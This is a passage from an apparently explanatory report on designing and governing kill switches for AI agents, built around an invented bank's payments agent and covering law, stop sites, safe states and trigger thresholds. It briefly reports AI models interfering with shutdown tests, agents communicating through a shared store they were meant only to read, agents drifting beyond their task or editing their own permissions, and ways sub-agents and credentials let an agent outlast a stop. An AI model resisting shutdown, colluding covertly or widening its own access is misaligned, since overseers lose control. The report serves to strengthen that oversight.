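Article 25 can make a bank responsible for an AI system whose model another company runs. If the bank turned a general-purpose drafting assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system and have to ensure that overseers could stop it. The company that trained the model would still run it and would owe the bank information and reasonable technical access, but mainly to help show that the system complies with the Act. The company could avoid even this duty by specifying in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Before making the change, the bank should settle in its contract how the model can be stopped.

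None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that an amendment that received final approval in June 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The 2027 date is for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the 2028 date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act will probably not require a stop button for the payments agent, because paying suppliers is not on its list of high-risk uses. The agent meets most of the selection criteria above, but the bank would have to choose to put it in the higher tier. The Act does cover an AI system that scores loan applicants, even if the system works slowly and a person reviews every result. It treats the two differently because its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights rather than a company's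 money.

### The EU's rule for algorithmic trading

The EU already has a more exact stopping rule in financial law. Since January 2018, Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality", and a separate article requires that compliance staff either have access to it or can always reach the people who do. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order.

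The trading rule is narrower than Article 14 of the AI Act but much easier to check. An examiner can ask a firm to show that it can cancel every open order, whereas two competent engineers might disagree about whether an agent has halted in a safe state. The trading rule can be so specific because all the firms it covers do the same thing. An unfilled order is easy to define, and cancelling it usually leaves nothing half finished. A law covering every kind of high-risk AI could hardly specify the equivalent for a medical device, a border-control system and an exam-grading tool.

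The rule also depends on what the firm does, regardless of the software's intended purpose or tier. An investment firm that let a general-purpose agent trade by algorithm would need the kill functionality, just as it would for a conventional program. This approach suits general-purpose agents better than classifying them by intended use, but it only works in industries where legislators have already identified the dangerous action.

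Cancelling open orders would not have been enough at Knight Capital, because the router would have kept sending new ones. The invented bank needs a stop that cancels the payments still in the queue and prevents the agent from adding more.

### India's guidance for banks

The Reserve Bank of India's draft is closer to the bank's problem than either EU rule, because it covers AI models in many kinds of financial institution and addresses the stop and the fallback together. It calls for ways to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, "including kill-switch arrangements", and for continuity plans in case a model fails, becomes unavailable or performs worse. These plans would include fallbacks such as manual work, a substitute model or a backup. How much continuity planning a model needs depends partly on its tier.

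Continuity plans usually cover systems that have crashed, but a bank may also have to stop one that is still running and producing bad results. The draft covers this case, the usual one for a kill switch, because it includes declining performance. A fallback that uses the same model or the same faulty data would not help.

The Reserve Bank of India (2026) invited comments on the draft guidance until 24 July and issued the final version on 3 December 2026. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, the final text keeps human oversight and the ability to shut models down through kill switches. But the central bank describes it as "in the nature of Guidance" and sets no date for implementation. It also declined suggestions to prescribe a uniform standard for kill switches, so each institution must decide what is adequate.

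In the draft, the board's risk committee would have approved the use of high-risk models. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports that under the final version a committee of senior managers will do so, while the board approves the overall policy. She also describes additional requirements for AI that can use tools or act independently, including human oversight and checks on its outputs. The invented payments agent would fall into this group. Neither report covers what happened to the continuity plans in the final version, so an Indian bank should check that text before relying on the draft.

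Another change excludes deterministic, rule-based software from the definition of a model. Knight's order router would probably not have counted as a model, although Mint notes that institutions must still apply "appropriate risk management and governance processes" to such tools if they are material to the business. Despite the exclusion, a bank should have a way to stop fast conventional software.

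### Voluntary standards

Two widely used standards also deal with stopping AI systems, but neither is law. MANAGE 2.4, a provision of the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for working mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for people to know their responsibilities in doing so. This describes a pre-approved kill switch well, since it covers the mechanism, the authority to use it and a rough trigger.

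ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is less demanding. According to Perez, the relevant text is in a guidance annex, which suggests that a plan for handling failures include a way to roll the system back and support for turning features off. An organisation could follow that suggestion without giving anybody advance permission to act.

Both documents can still have legal effect, because a customer can write them into a contract and a court may consider them when judging what a careful organisation would have done. NIST's provision is the better basis for a bank's written procedure.

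### How common binding requirements are

Few AI laws require anyone to be able to stop a system. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international principles, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in seven. These are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. He counts any provision that lets an authority order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires that the system can be halted.

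Only three of the seven laws (the EU's, Vietnam's and the older Korean one) provide a way to stop a running system. The others mostly apply to a service or to someone's right to use it. California's law, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Vietnam's law imposes the clearest duty on firms. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must take technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system, and must notify the authorities.

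The total of forty makes such requirements look rarer than they are. It includes thirteen statutes from twelve American states that all deal with companion chatbots for people who may be in distress. Counting those statutes as one entry would raise the share from 17.5% (7 of 40) to 25% (7 of 28). The total also includes company policies and voluntary standards, which could hardly contain binding law.

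Perez also excludes laws, such as vehicle codes, that cover activities that existed before AI was used in them. That is presumably why his forty instruments do not include the EU's trading rule, even though it imposes one of the most specific stopping duties on any firm. The survey therefore supports a claim about laws written for AI, but it cannot show that a particular company has no duty to maintain a switch. Someone checking a company's obligations should start with the rules for its industry.

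The United States has no AI law that requires a firm to be able to halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither requires the developer to stop the model. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down.

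### The developers' own policies

The developers of the most advanced models have published safety policies, but those policies did not provide for halting a model already running. In a paper dated 4 October 2026, Perez examined version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in certain circumstances. Google DeepMind commits to withholding deployment when the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches its highest danger threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. All of these commitments apply before a model goes into use or while the company is still developing it.

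Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard is more useful to a deployer. It calls for the people responsible for oversight to understand when and how to interrupt a system, and for developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every user. But it assumes the controls for doing this already exist and does not require anyone to build them.

A developer can add to these policies by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signatories commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if they cannot determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each signatory decides this for itself, and a commitment to withdraw a model from the market gives little indication of how quickly a customer's agent would stop.

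A developer may be able to stop its models even if it has made no written commitment to do so. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from all customers. A bank that builds an agent on an outside model needs its own way to cut off the agent in case the developer is slow to act, and a fallback in case the developer withdraws the model while the agent is working well.

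## Designing the stop and the safe state

The main program of the invented bank's payments agent runs on a rented cloud server, and the language model it uses runs on a vendor's computers. The program passes the model's requests to the bank's payment system, which queues each payment and sends it about three minutes later. The bank has to decide where to interrupt the agent, in what order to shut down its parts and what to do with unfinished payments.

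### Six places to stop an agent

Perez identifies six stop sites, which are places where somebody can interrupt a running agent. None of them stops everything.

| Stop site | What halts | What continues | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model produces nothing new | Instructions it has already issued | The model's provider |
| Tool access | The agent's use of the blocked tool | The program, which may retry or find another route | The deployer |
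| The program's server | The program | The model, which still serves other users; the program too, if it restarts elsewhere | The deployer or a cloud company |
| The model's servers | All replies from the model | The program, and any requests it has already made to tools | The model's provider |
| Processors | Access to the chips | Chips already acquired, because export controls cover purchase and not operation | The chip maker or a regulator |
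| Power supply | The equipment that loses power | Anything running elsewhere | The utility or data centre |

The bank should first cut off the agent's access to tools, because it controls its own payment system and blocking the agent there affects no other customer of the vendor. Perez warns that an agent cut off from one tool may try another, but the bank can largely prevent this by having the payment system reject the agent's requests, whichever route they take. If the bank also has a web portal for urgent transfers, it must block the agent there too.

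Stopping the agent by cutting off the model is slower and less precise. The vendor can close the bank's account, or the bank can cancel its own key to the model, and either step will stop new output to this agent. Shutting down the model's servers would also cut off every other customer. Even after the bank loses access or the servers shut down, the program could still carry out the last instructions it received.

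Shutting down the server an agent runs on stops the agent, but many cloud services automatically restart programs that stop unexpectedly. Unless an engineer turns this feature off, the agent may be running again within seconds.

Few deployers can intervene at the processor level. Perez describes proposals for chips that would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their authorisation, but no law in force covers intervention at this level. Deployers can cut the power to equipment in their own building, although this may corrupt the logs that investigators need. When an agent controls physical equipment, such as an oven, Perez recommends a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password.

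### Delegated tasks and credentials

An agent can hand part of its work to other agents. Suppose the payments agent passes disputed invoices to a second agent, which writes to the suppliers and schedules the agreed payments for 6 a.m. the next day. Shutting down the first agent doesn't stop the second, which is a separate program with its own instructions. Even if the bank shuts down both, the payments may still go out at 6 a.m., because the payment system has already scheduled them.

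Credentials cause the same problem. A digital key normally works for whoever presents it until it expires or the service that accepts it cancels it. If the payments agent has given the second agent a separate key, that key still works after the payments agent's key is cancelled.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises shutdown guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, for treating shutdown as ending a single entity, although an agent may already have delegated tasks, distributed keys and started parallel work. The article recommends several layers of control: a stop that records the agent's state, quarantine and reversal of its changes, restrictions on messages between agents, and limits on how fast an agent can act and how much it can spend. It promotes its author's catalogue of 48 controls and reports no tests of them, but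 the criticism is sound because it follows from how the software works.

The bank needs a register of every sub-agent and credential, and the payments agent must not be able to edit that register. The simplest way to keep it complete is to let only the bank's own software start sub-agents and issue credentials. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent credentials that expire and an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. Expiry limits the damage if somebody overlooks a credential. The fault costs 500 euros a minute, so an overlooked credential could cost the bank up to 30,000 euros if it lasts an hour, or up to 2,500 euros if it lasts five minutes.

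A register won't include agents that cooperate without permission. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Perez notes that this channel was another stop site, missing from his list of six. A bank that runs several agents should therefore know which files and databases more than one of them can write to, and be able to cut off that access.

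### Immediate and ordered shutdown

Designers of factory machines have long had to choose between an immediate stop and an orderly one. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises. The standard doesn't cover software agents, so the last column is an analogy.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for the payments agent |
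|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Kill the program and cancel all its credentials at once |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop under power, then loses power | Refuse new payments, deal with those in progress, then cancel the credentials |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | Pause the agent and leave its credentials valid |

A Category 0 stop cuts the machine's power, but the machine may coast for some time, so this category is not always the safest. Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D* warns operators to keep people out of the area until the machine stops. A machine that keeps its power can use it to brake. No category is best for all machines, and Schneider Electric explains that the choice depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do.

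According to *Stop Category*, a definition from the industrial sensor maker wenglor, stop categories 0 and 1 are acceptable in an emergency but category 2 is not. The same rule makes sense for agents. A "pause" button that leaves the agent's credentials valid is convenient for maintenance, but a software error or an attacker could restart the agent.

Stopping a chemical plant too abruptly can cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent. Perez explains that a running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic gas release. Plants therefore have pre-designed shutdown sequences, and sensors that start an automatic shutdown when a measurement crosses a threshold. If the shutdown fails, relief valves and physical containment provide further protection.

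An abrupt stop can also do harm in software. Suppose a payment takes 30 seconds to pass through the banking network, after which the agent marks the invoice as paid. At ten payments a minute, about five are in transit at any moment. If the bank kills the agent, those five payments will still arrive, but the invoices will look unpaid. A clerk who takes over may pay them again, at a cost of 2,500 euros.

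The bank can avoid this without slowing the stop by using a different method for each part of the system. It can safely reject new requests immediately, since a rejected payment leaves nothing half finished, but payments in transit need an orderly procedure. The US Federal Aviation Administration made a similar distinction when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

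### The safe state

A halted system is in a safe state when neither it nor its unfinished work does further harm. The AI Act does not define the term, so the organisation has to write its own definition for each system.

The rail disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows that a system can stop and still be unsafe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. He set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which held their pressure only while a locomotive was running. That night the locomotive caught fire. Perez recounts that firefighters shut off its fuel and, as railway instructions directed, switched off its electrical breakers. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

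A safe state should therefore last without anyone or anything having to maintain it. The bank's frozen queue would fail this test if the payment system automatically released held payments at the end of each day, because the wrong payments would then go out after staff had gone home.

Halting an agent may also leave an essential service not running. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Switching off the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. For systems like this, the safe state has to include a fallback that provides a minimum service.

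The bank could define its safe state as one in which no payment can leave on the agent's authority, every payment has a known status or is labelled as unknown, urgent suppliers are still being paid, and all of this would remain true over a long weekend. An auditor could check each condition, which would be difficult with the phrase "safe state" alone.

### Graduated stops

The bank can also design responses short of a full halt. TechTarget describes several, including slowing an agent down, quarantining one session or queue, and using "circuit breakers" that automatically stop only the malfunctioning part.

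To compare them, suppose all 60 wrong payments an hour are among the 90 that go to suppliers who recently changed their bank details.

| Setting | What the agent can still do | Loss per hour | Correct payments held up per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle to 60 payments an hour | Pay all suppliers, slowly | 3,000 euros | 486 |
| Read-only | Read invoices and draft payments | None | 540 |
| Suspend payments to changed accounts | Pay everyone else | None | 30 |
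| Full halt | Nothing | None | 540 |

Suspending one function is the best choice if the bank knows where the fault is. Read-only mode holds up as many payments as a full halt, but the agent can keep preparing drafts for clerks to check, and engineers can observe the fault without the bank losing money. Read-only mode is unsuitable if somebody may have hijacked the agent, because the agent could still leak the bank records it can read.

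The case for graduated settings is strongest when AI is embedded in a larger service. IT Brew points out that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. With an intermediate setting, the bank with the unreliable fraud-detection model could keep some protection by stopping the model from blocking payments but letting it flag suspicious ones for human review. A milder setting is also easier to use when evidence is weak. An officer who can only shut down the whole service may wait for certainty while the harm continues.

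The main objection to intermediate steps is that they take time. Suppose the duty officer suspends payments to changed accounts, watches for five minutes and finds that the fault is somewhere else. Those five minutes have cost 2,500 euros. They would have cost 25,000 euros if every payment were wrong, and about 50 million dollars at Knight Capital's average rate of loss. Having more options also gives people more to argue about in an emergency.

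Whether to begin with a full stop or a milder restriction depends on how the harm from the fault compares with the harm from the halt. If a needless two-hour stop costs the bank 1,500 euros, halting the agent costs 12.50 euros a minute, while the fault costs 500 euros a minute. The bank should therefore stop all payments first and restore the unaffected functions once it understands the problem. TechTarget generally favours limited responses, but it also suggests disabling a financial agent and blocking all its access if it is misrouting transactions. For an embedded system whose errors do little harm but whose absence would do a lot, it is sensible to try the mildest setting first.

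In either case, the bank should decide the starting point in advance, so nobody has to compare these costs during an incident. It should also set a time limit for any intermediate step. If that step hasn't stopped the losses after two minutes, for example, the full halt should follow automatically.

### Securing the switch

Tests have found that some AI models interfere with attempts to shut them down, but agents can also be too obedient. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges. TechTarget's claim that an agent able to ignore a stop command will do so is therefore too strong.

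Keeping the agent out of the decision solves both problems. Separate software should check who issued the command and whether that person may order this particular stop, and then carry it out. Perez argues that the agent should not be able to decide whether it must obey a valid command, or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command. An agent that can assess whether a stop is justified effectively has a veto. The bank's agent doesn't need to receive a stop command at all, because the payment system can start rejecting its requests.

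The agent must also be unable to alter the switch indirectly, so it should have no access to the list of authorised officers, the register of credentials, the settings of the payment system or the logs. This matters especially for agents that write software or manage computers, because they may have administrator rights over the machines the switch depends on.

Outsiders may attack the switch as well. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker who disables the switch is more dangerous than one who triggers it needlessly, so changing the bank's switch should require two people even if using it requires only one.

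The designer also has to decide what happens if the connection to the switch fails. TechTarget recommends that an agent move into a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its controls. Railways adopted a similar principle. Under an 1898 rule book that Perez consulted, a driver whose train set off a warning charge on the track had to treat the lack of any further signal as a danger signal.

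The bank could achieve this with a permit that the switch renews every minute. If the payment system doesn't receive a renewal, it stops accepting the agent's payments. With a short permit, a minor network fault will halt payments unnecessarily, but a long one leaves a faulty agent running if the connection is down. At 500 euros a minute, a one-minute permit limits the additional loss to 500 euros and a ten-minute permit to 5,000. A second, independent connection would reduce unnecessary stops, so the bank could keep the permit short.

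### Commercial kill switches

Several vendors sell products that can stop agents. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises its AI Kill Switch as a way to "terminate rogue agents at the root". According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, CrowdStrike claims the product can terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from relaunching and cut off its access to the corporate network.

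SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) reports that the kill switch is part of a product called Falcon Guardian, which acts on the device where the agent runs. In Perez's terms, it acts on the program's server and has some control over tool access. On CrowdStrike's description, the product could do part of the bank's work, but the description doesn't suggest that it would freeze a queue of payments or stop a sub-agent on another company's computers. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. A buyer should compare any such product with a written list of the sites, credentials and unfinished work that the stop has to cover.

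### A specification for the payments agent

The bank's specification first defines the scope of the stop, which covers the agent's program, its sub-agents, its key to the vendor's model, and its access to the payment system and the urgent-transfer portal. The stop doesn't cover other agents or payments made by employees. A single command starts the whole procedure, so the duty officer doesn't have to remember the order of the steps.

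| Deadline after the command | Action | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The payment system and the portal reject all requests from the agent and its sub-agents | Both reject a test request |
| 20 seconds | The payment system freezes the agent's queued and scheduled payments, with no automatic release | The number of held payments stays constant |
| 2 minutes | The bank's software cancels every credential on the register and issues no new ones | Each service lists no valid credentials for these agents |
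| 5 minutes | The payment system labels each payment as sent, held or unknown | The totals match the number of payments requested |
| 8 minutes | Engineers copy the agent's task list, memory and settings to separate storage | The copy opens on another computer |
| 10 minutes | Engineers shut down the agent and its sub-agents and turn off automatic restart | The cloud account shows none of them running |
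| 30 minutes | Clerks start paying urgent invoices | The first payment arrives |

The full procedure takes half an hour, but the losses end after 20 seconds. If it took 10 minutes to notice the fault and 2 to decide, the bank would lose about 6,200 euros. It would lose 11,000 if payments continued for the ten minutes a stop used to take. TechTarget recommends that a switch work within fractions of a second, but cutting the first two steps from 20 seconds to one would save the bank only about 160 euros. At Knight's average rate of loss, stopping 19 seconds sooner would have saved more than 3 million dollars. The deadlines should therefore reflect how fast the particular system can lose money or cause injury.

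**Queued and half-finished payments.** About 30 payments are in the queue at any moment, and on average 3 of them are wrong. If the bank blocked the agent but not the queue, those 3 would go out within three minutes and cost 1,500 euros. Once the queue is frozen, a clerk can check it in an hour, release the correct payments and cancel the rest. Payments in transit are labelled "unknown", and nobody may pay those invoices again until the bank has confirmed whether the money arrived. The payment system applies the labels rather than the agent, because a faulty agent's records may be wrong.

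**Credentials.** Cancellation covers keys the agent has passed to sub-agents and the key its program uses to call the vendor's model. The clerks and engineers need separate logins, because if they share the agent's credentials, the third step will lock them out when they have to take over.

**Logs.** The bank records every request, payment and stop command as it happens, in storage where the agent can't change or delete them. The copy made at eight minutes adds the agent's working memory, which would disappear when the program shuts down. The bank makes this copy after blocking payments so that collecting evidence never prolongs the loss. The bank can't copy the vendor's model, so its contract should require the vendor to preserve its own logs and keep that version of the model available for the investigation. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would similarly require developers to preserve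 a model and its operating data when the government ordered a stop.

**Fallback.** Making all of the agent's 600 payments an hour by hand would take 20 clerks. Perez suggests that institutions such as banks and hospitals should instead guarantee a defined minimum service during an interruption. If only 60 of those payments are due that day, two clerks can make them, and the other suppliers can wait. The clerks work from the original invoices, because the agent's drafts may contain the same errors as its payments.

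**Confirmation.** The duty officer's screen shows each step as it finishes. Without that feedback, people may assume that the switch has failed and improvise. Perez describes an incident at Holland Park station in London in 2013, when smoke filled an Underground carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but they saw no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

The specification requires an engineer to confirm that the agent has stopped by inspecting the schedules, asking the vendor whether its model is still receiving requests under the bank's account, and checking again after the next batch of payments is due. The bank can't accept the agent's own report, and inactivity isn't proof either, because a task scheduled for the next morning does nothing until then. If any activity continues, the bank closes the route that activity is using and repeats the procedure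 from the first step.

### Holding payments before they leave

The bank could reduce its losses further by keeping payments in the queue for longer. Perez recommends keeping certain actions reversible for longer, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping a deleted file recoverable. If each payment waited 30 minutes, a bank that noticed the fault in 10 minutes and stopped the agent within 13 would still have every wrong payment in its queue and would lose nothing.

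The half-hour delay works only if the bank checks payments while they are waiting. If the bank first learns of a problem when a supplier calls about receiving the wrong amount, the delay also postpones that call by half an hour, and the bank loses as much as it would have without the delay.

Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting would itself be dangerous. The payments agent is a good candidate because half an hour makes little difference to a supplier who gives 30 days' credit. An agent that trades shares or adjusts a patient's medication may be unable to wait, so its designers will have to rely on strict limits on each action and a faster stop.

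## Setting the trigger conditions

The bank's kill switch stops the losses within 20 seconds of a command, but the duty officer still has to know when to give it. She needs conditions that anyone can check against a record. An instruction to stop the agent whenever it behaves unsafely would help her little, because two careful people could disagree about whether the same payments were unsafe.

Official guidance also favours such conditions. In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced a framework for companies that deploy agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the framework calls for continuous monitoring with alert thresholds and failsafe mechanisms. The bank still has to choose its own thresholds.

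### Five kinds of condition

Five kinds of evidence can justify stopping the payments agent. Some permit the officer to stop it and others require her to.

| Condition | Measurable version for the payments agent | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on harm | More than 5 of the last 100 payments have no matching invoice | Permitted |
| Limit on harm | Confirmed wrong payments exceed 5,000 euros in an hour | Required |
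| Breach of permitted scope | The agent makes three requests in an hour to pay accounts outside the approved supplier list | Permitted |
| Breach of permitted scope | The agent tries to change its own permissions or spending limit | Required |
| Loss of monitoring | No payment records reach the protected log for two minutes | Required |
| Confirmed compromise | An engineer confirms that an outsider has used the agent's credentials or given it instructions | Required |
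| Failure to obey a lesser command | The agent requests a payment more than 30 seconds after an order to pause | Required |

**Harm.** The faulty agent makes about one wrong payment a minute, so it would pass the limit on unmatched payments in about six minutes. It would take longer to pass the limit on confirmed losses, because somebody has to verify each wrong payment, but passing that limit is much clearer evidence of harm.

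Limits on individual payments can miss harm that builds up in small steps. An agent could split a 20,000-euro payment into forty ordinary-looking payments of 500 euros. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step seems to justify stopping it. He cites a study by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a monitor detected 94.7% of violations and gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. The bank should therefore also limit running totals, such as the amount it pays each supplier in a month compared with the amount invoiced.

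**Scope.** A breach of scope is often easier to detect than harm, because software outside the agent can check each request against a list. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker, a program that every tool request must pass through, which makes this check without using a model. In the paper's own tests, the broker blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded under a default setup, including the use of a stolen token. The bank can also count refusals. A single refusal may only mean that the supplier list is out of date, but an attempt by an invoice-paying agent to edit its own permissions is more serious, because the agent has no reason to do so.

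A gap in the monitoring log leaves the bank unable to detect a fault, though the gap itself isn't evidence of one. At Knight Capital, the monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heaviest.

**When a pause or cancel command fails.** An agent may keep acting after a pause order even if it isn't resisting the order. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the controls in several frameworks (toolkits for building agents), using small programs that involved no language model. An action could take effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled, or finish after it had reported a timeout. A request that arrives after a pause order is reason enough for a full halt because it shows that the milder control has failed, even though it doesn't show that the agent is disobedient.

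### Permission and obligation

A permissive condition suits evidence with several likely explanations. Six unmatched payments may mean the agent is faulty or the invoice records are late, and the officer can find out which. A mandatory condition suits cases where further thought is unlikely to change the decision, or where the delay would do more harm than the thought would prevent. To keep the officer from using a permissive condition as an excuse to do nothing, the procedure can give her five minutes to stop the agent or record why she hasn't.

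Making a stop mandatory doesn't ensure that it happens. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project that found they do so in only about 3% of cases. The industry responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore.

People also explain alarms away. In 2014 alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, warned of high pressure in the equipment. Staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. A rule that required action at a stated pressure, whatever the suspected cause, would have made that mistake less likely.

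### Automatic and human triggers

The bank should automate the mandatory stops whose triggers software can measure reliably, such as a gap in the log or a payment request after a pause. Software can check every request at any hour, and the stop does not depend on someone being willing to press a button. TechTarget recommends automatic "circuit breakers" that monitor measures such as spending and request rates, with a manual button as a last resort for faults they miss. A person still has to judge whether a supplier's complaint is credible or whether an outsider has taken control of the agent.

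ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes an automatic trigger in a commercial product. The software detects when the same record sets off the same agent too many times in a day, which runs up charges without doing useful work. It e-mails warnings to the people responsible. If the problem continues for a third consecutive day, its "enforce" mode disables whatever is launching the agent, according to ServiceNow. Waiting until the third day is reasonable for wasted fees but far too slow for supplier payments. The fault at the bank would cost 480,000 euros in the first two eight-hour days.

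### The probability that justifies a stop

Suppose an alarm has sounded and the officer doesn't know whether the agent is faulty. If she halts it, the bank bears the cost of the disruption whether or not there is a fault. If she lets it run, the bank loses money only if there is one. Compared with doing nothing, halting is the better choice when

probability of a fault × harm avoided > cost of stopping

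Dividing both sides by the harm avoided gives the threshold:

threshold probability = cost of stopping ÷ harm avoided

The harm avoided is 30,000 euros an hour, but the cost of stopping depends on the day. The earlier estimate of 1,500 euros for a needless two-hour stop, or 750 euros an hour, was for an ordinary day and gives a threshold of 750 ÷ 30,000, or 2.5%. Suppose that the disruption costs 4,000 euros an hour on the last working day of the month, when many invoices fall due. The threshold is then 4,000 ÷ 30,000, or 13.3%.

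Both thresholds are far below 50%. Someone who waits until a fault seems more likely than not will usually wait too long, because a needless stop costs the bank much less than an undetected fault.

### What one alarm proves

An alarm that seems accurate may still be wrong most of the time. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) explains that people commit the base-rate fallacy when they expect a positive result to mean a real fault and forget how rare faults are. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that his warning still holds.

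Suppose the payments agent is faulty in 1 hour out of every 1,000. An invoice alarm, which compares payments with the bank's invoice records, sounds in 90% of faulty hours and in 1% of healthy ones. An account alarm has the same rates but asks the receiving banks whether each account belongs to the supplier. For now, assume that the two alarms' errors are independent. Over 100,000 hours the bank could expect these results:

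| | Faulty hours | Healthy hours | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| The invoice alarm sounds | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Both alarms sound | 81 | 10 | 89% |

When only the invoice alarm sounds, the probability of a fault rises about 83-fold to 8.3%, which is still below the month-end threshold. If the account alarm sounds too, the probability rises to 89% and the officer should halt the agent.

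When only the invoice alarm sounds, she should throttle the agent and order a quick check. She can lift the throttle after ten minutes, before most suppliers notice a delay, whereas a halted agent needs approval to restart. If there is a fault, the throttled agent loses about 500 euros in those ten minutes. Throttling is no easier to justify than a halt if both last for hours, because cutting the agent to 60 payments an hour prevents 90% of the losses but also delays 90% of the correct payments.

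Four clerks could compare 20 recent payments with the original invoices in that time, at two minutes per payment. If 10% of payments are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Checking first makes sense even on an ordinary day, when 8.3% exceeds the 2.5% threshold, because that threshold comes from comparing halting only with doing nothing.

The checks take little time. An agent that runs for 2,000 hours a year will produce about 20 false alarms, which clerks would need about 13 hours in total to check. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a system for detecting malicious commands produced far more false alarms than expected. It still recommends having analysts sift through them, because adjusting the system to produce fewer would risk missing real attacks. The same reasoning applies to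 the bank, which would miss 19% of the faulty hours if it investigated only when both alarms sounded.

The false-alarm rate has to refer to a stated period. A 1% false-alarm rate per hour is tolerable, but an alarm that runs a separate test every minute, with a 1% chance of error each time, would go off in about 45% of hours when nothing is wrong.

### Alarms that share a cause

The 89% figure holds only if the two alarms make mistakes independently. If the account alarm instead takes its data from the bank's own invoice records, late records may set off both alarms even though the agent is working properly.

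Even a small overlap in the causes of false soundings sharply lowers the probability that there is a fault when both alarms sound. If one in ten of the invoice alarm's false soundings has a cause that also sets off the account alarm, both will sound in about 109 healthy hours instead of 10, and the probability drops from 89% to 43%. If half of them have a shared cause, it drops to 14%, barely above the month-end threshold. If the alarms always sound together, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 8.3%.

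Alarms that rely on the same data can also fail together. If a fault corrupts the supplier file and both alarms use it, both may stay silent while the money leaves. The bank should therefore choose alarms that use different data, and its test records should show how often they have sounded together when the system was working normally. A call from an unpaid supplier may be better evidence than a third alarm built on the same database.

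### Severe and irreversible harm

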